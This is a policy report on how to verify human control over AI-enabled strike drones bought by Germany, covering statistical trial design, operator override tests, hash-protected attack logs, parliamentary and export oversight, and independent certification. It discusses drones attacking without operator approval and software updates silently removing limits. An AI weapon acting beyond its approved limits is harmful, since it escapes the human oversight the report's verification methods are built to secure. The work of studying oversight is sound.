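*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a partial solution. A register would list each system and the current state of its AI model, and the legal weapons review would apply only to that registered state. A separate chip on board would block any manoeuvre outside the permitted limits, with or without a communications link. An ordinary software update could not remove a limit unnoticed, provided it could not also change the chip. The drone would also send its records when it reconnects, but a strike drone that has hit its target never reconnects.

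### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers cut the link between a drone and its operator before the operator has confirmed a target, and count a violation if the drone attacks anyway. They run 14 trials, the number of missions in the leaked Ukrainian evaluation, and see no violations. A drone that attacked without approval about 19 per cent of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 14 (0.807¹⁴ ≈ 0.05). The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 19 per cent.

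In general, *n* trials without a violation rule out rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly three divided by *n*.

| Trials without a violation | Highest rate still possible at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing that the violation rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a violation. If one violation occurs, the testers need 473 trials in total to support the same claim. A rate of 1 per cent may still be too high. If all of the roughly 4,350 HX-2s in the German contract lost their links before confirmation, about 43 would attack without anyone's approval.

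Three hundred trials are affordable. A drone that passes this test flies home and can be used again. Even if every trial destroyed a drone, the drones would cost about €18 million in total, based on the roughly €61,500 each implied by the German contract. That is 7 per cent of the contract's reported value. Testers could also do much of the work on a bench by feeding recorded video to the drone's computer and simulating a radio failure.

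The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Software that behaves correctly once will usually do so again in an identical scene, so 300 repetitions of one scene provide little more evidence than a single trial. Testers need to vary the weather, the terrain, the nearby vehicles and the moment the link fails.

They should also search for conditions that cause failures. OpenSBT, a free program maintained at fortiss, searches simulated traffic for situations in which an automatic emergency brake fails. Sofia and colleagues suggest using the same kind of search for jamming and false navigation signals, which it has not yet covered. Such a search may find overnight a failure that 300 random trials would miss, but it cannot measure how often a drone fails in ordinary use because it looks for the worst cases.

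### Testing the operator

A drone that always waits for approval gives little protection if its operator approves everything. Given the research on automation bias, buyers should not take the operator's judgement for granted.

The test suggested for the uncrewed Gepard, in which trained operators must reject at least nine in ten wrong targets, would suit strike drones too. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the operators would have to reject 96 out of 100. The wrong targets must be fairly rare, or the operators will become more suspicious than they would be in combat. If one suggestion in 20 is wrong, 100 wrong targets require 2,000 decisions. Twenty operators could make them in 50 minutes each, at 30 seconds a decision. Testers would also have to count how often operators reject correct targets, since somebody who rejected everything would otherwise get full marks. (Mistakes by the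 same person are not fully independent, so more operators would be better than longer sessions.)

The ability to abort a mission also needs testing. Sofia and colleagues write that human control is "not yet a validated interface" and call for studies in which real operators try to override and abort missions. They insist that the command must reach the drone over the kind of connection soldiers will have, because a study with a perfect radio link would not show whether the interface works in the field. They schedule this work for 2029 and 2030, about two years after the brigade in Lithuania is due to start receiving its drones.

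For software that takes instructions in ordinary language, *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes a further test. A panel of military operators writes typical instructions, including commands to abort, and records what each one means. Testers then measure how far the AI's interpretation differs from that meaning, both in normal conditions and when someone has manipulated the information it receives. The test is useful when a commander tells a swarm to "leave the bridge alone", but adds little when an HX-2 operator presses a button to confirm a target.

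### Records of real attacks

Trials show what a drone can do under supervision, but an outsider needs records to check how an army uses it in war. Altmann has the most developed scheme for preventing the falsification of such records. He and the physicist Mark Gubrud first proposed it in 2013 as a way to verify a ban on autonomous weapons.

The army would store a full record of each attack in a "black box" at the control station, including the video the operator saw, a recording of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and the commander. A computer then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can work out the record from the hash, so the army can give the hash to an outside body immediately. Months later, when the details no longer matter militarily, that body picks some attacks and asks for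 the full records. If they produce the same hashes, nobody has changed them since.

In weapons that survive an attack, a second onboard recorder confirms the order of events. A strike drone destroys its recorder when it hits, so Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station before it strikes. He says the rules for such weapons still need to be worked out.

If an HX-2 loses its link after approval, this scheme would show that a person approved the target and what that person saw, but not the last part of the flight. A drone that loses its link before approval and never comes back is harder to check. It may have crashed, been shot down by the enemy, or attacked something by itself, and the control station's record looks the same in all three cases. An army could at least count these drones. If 1,000 take off, 600 attack with approval and 350 return, 50 remain unexplained, and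 nobody could honestly claim that a human had approved every attack without accounting for those 50.

As with trials, if an outside body picked 300 attacks at random, checked their records and found an approval for each, the rate of unapproved attacks would probably be below 1 per cent. The result would mean very little if the army picked the attacks, or if logs tended to be missing for missions with heavy jamming.

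Hashes also cannot show that a record was true when the army made it. Wreckage provides some independent evidence, as it did with the Russian drones that had no antenna or modem. Zachary Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, adds that a drone without a chip for AI probably could not have chosen its own target. The HX-2 can receive commands and runs AI on board, so its hardware would not show whether a person or the AI chose the target. That evidence would be in its software and flight logs, which may be encrypted or destroyed in the explosion.

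Incident reports have a similar problem, because crews may never learn that a drone hit the wrong target. An army would have to compare the crews' reports with video from other drones and reports from people on the ground.

### Secrecy and the Bundestag

The AfD asked the German government whether Helsing's drones for Ukraine could choose between several targets, and whether a human could call off an attack. The party cited a Swiss newspaper's report that the drones dive on a target without any further order once they have recognised it. The government declined to answer either question, according to the Bundestag's *Zum möglichen Einsatz von KI-Drohnen aus deutscher Ko-Produktion in der Ukraine* (2025). Its reasons were Ukraine's security, a confidentiality agreement with Ukraine and the companies' trade secrets.

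In the same answer, the government said that the drones were not fully autonomous weapons completely outside human control. Members of parliament received this conclusion without the facts needed to check it. Ukraine's safety was a serious reason to withhold many details, such as server locations and the drones' exact abilities. It is less clear how it would have helped Russia to learn that an operator can abort an attack.

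Some of these reasons do not apply to the Bundeswehr's own drones. The government said that parliament is entitled to information only on matters for which the government is responsible, and that Ukraine is responsible for how it uses its weapons. But the ministry both buys and uses the Bundeswehr's drones. It can still invoke military secrecy and trade secrets, but security-cleared staff working for parliament could examine secret material without publishing it.

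Germany's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces might be able to check human-control claims. The commissioner watches over soldiers' basic rights and the principles of Innere Führung, may visit any unit unannounced and can ask the ministry for files. With a few engineers on the staff, the commissioner could compare the settings on a randomly chosen drone with the approved version, read a sample of logs and watch a trial with the link cut. The public would learn only whether each claim passed, for which software version and in how many trials. This is far less than the full evidence, but it would reveal little that an enemy could use.

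### Foreign users

Checking drones that Germany exports or pays for is harder. Ukraine holds its mission logs, and preparing them for German auditors is not a wartime priority. The German government also has a reason not to ask for them. It argued in 2025 that supplying the drones did not make Germany a party to the war, partly because Germany does not control how Ukraine uses them. Reading a sample of year-old logs would not give Germany that control, but cautious lawyers might still advise against requesting them.

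Export law gives the German government some leverage because companies need prior approval to transfer targeting software as well as weapons, even within the EU, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The government could demand a new licence before a company sends a foreign customer an update that lets drones search for targets without a communications link. When asked in 2026 how it prevents updates from turning exported drones into fully autonomous weapons, the government said only that it decides on licences case by case and considers the intended use, according to the Deutscher Bundestag. Customers that dislike the licence conditions can buy elsewhere, and Ukraine can build its own drones. Asking for records after the fact would probably drive away fewer customers than restricting what the drones can do in battle.

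### Commercial interest

Helsing and STARK know their drones best, but they earn money if the tests go well. The Bundeswehr is not neutral either. In December 2025 its most senior soldier, General Carsten Breuer, rejected reports of poor performance and said that Helsing's HX-2 and STARK's Virtus had hit their targets in more than 90 per cent of recent tests, a figure reported by Kohanets and Frolova in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*. Less than three months later, the defence ministry asked parliament for the money to buy the drones. Breuer may well have been right, but he had no reason to volunteer worse results.

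An independent laboratory would be better placed to check the claim. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), which covers military AI more generally, recommends that evaluators be independent of the firms they assess and publish their methods and overall results, with only narrow redactions for security. Such independence is scarce in this field. Fraunhofer's institutes work with the arms industry, and the fortiss paper that calls for better tests also offers fortiss as a technical partner to defence customers. Parliament could pay a laboratory directly for a fixed number of years, so that the laboratory's income did not depend on whether a drone passed its tests.

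The laboratory's results could lead to a certificate. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) calls for human control to be certified and for the division of tasks between person and machine to be fixed when design begins. The certificate should list a result for each statement instead of adding them up, because a total can hide a failure. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) measures human control with a weighted score for how well a state understands a weapon, can predict it, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit it afterwards. With the paper's illustrative weights, a weapon that nobody could override would lose only 0.3 of a point out of 1, so good documentation could make up for a missing abort command.

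International inspectors are unlikely to do this work soon. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight at all. Most major inspection regimes date from the last decades of the twentieth century, and states have not agreed on a treaty about autonomous weapons. But Altmann notes that his records could be useful before any treaty, if a trusted intermediary held the hashes and confirmed on request that a recording was authentic. Germany could start with its own drones without needing anyone else's consent.
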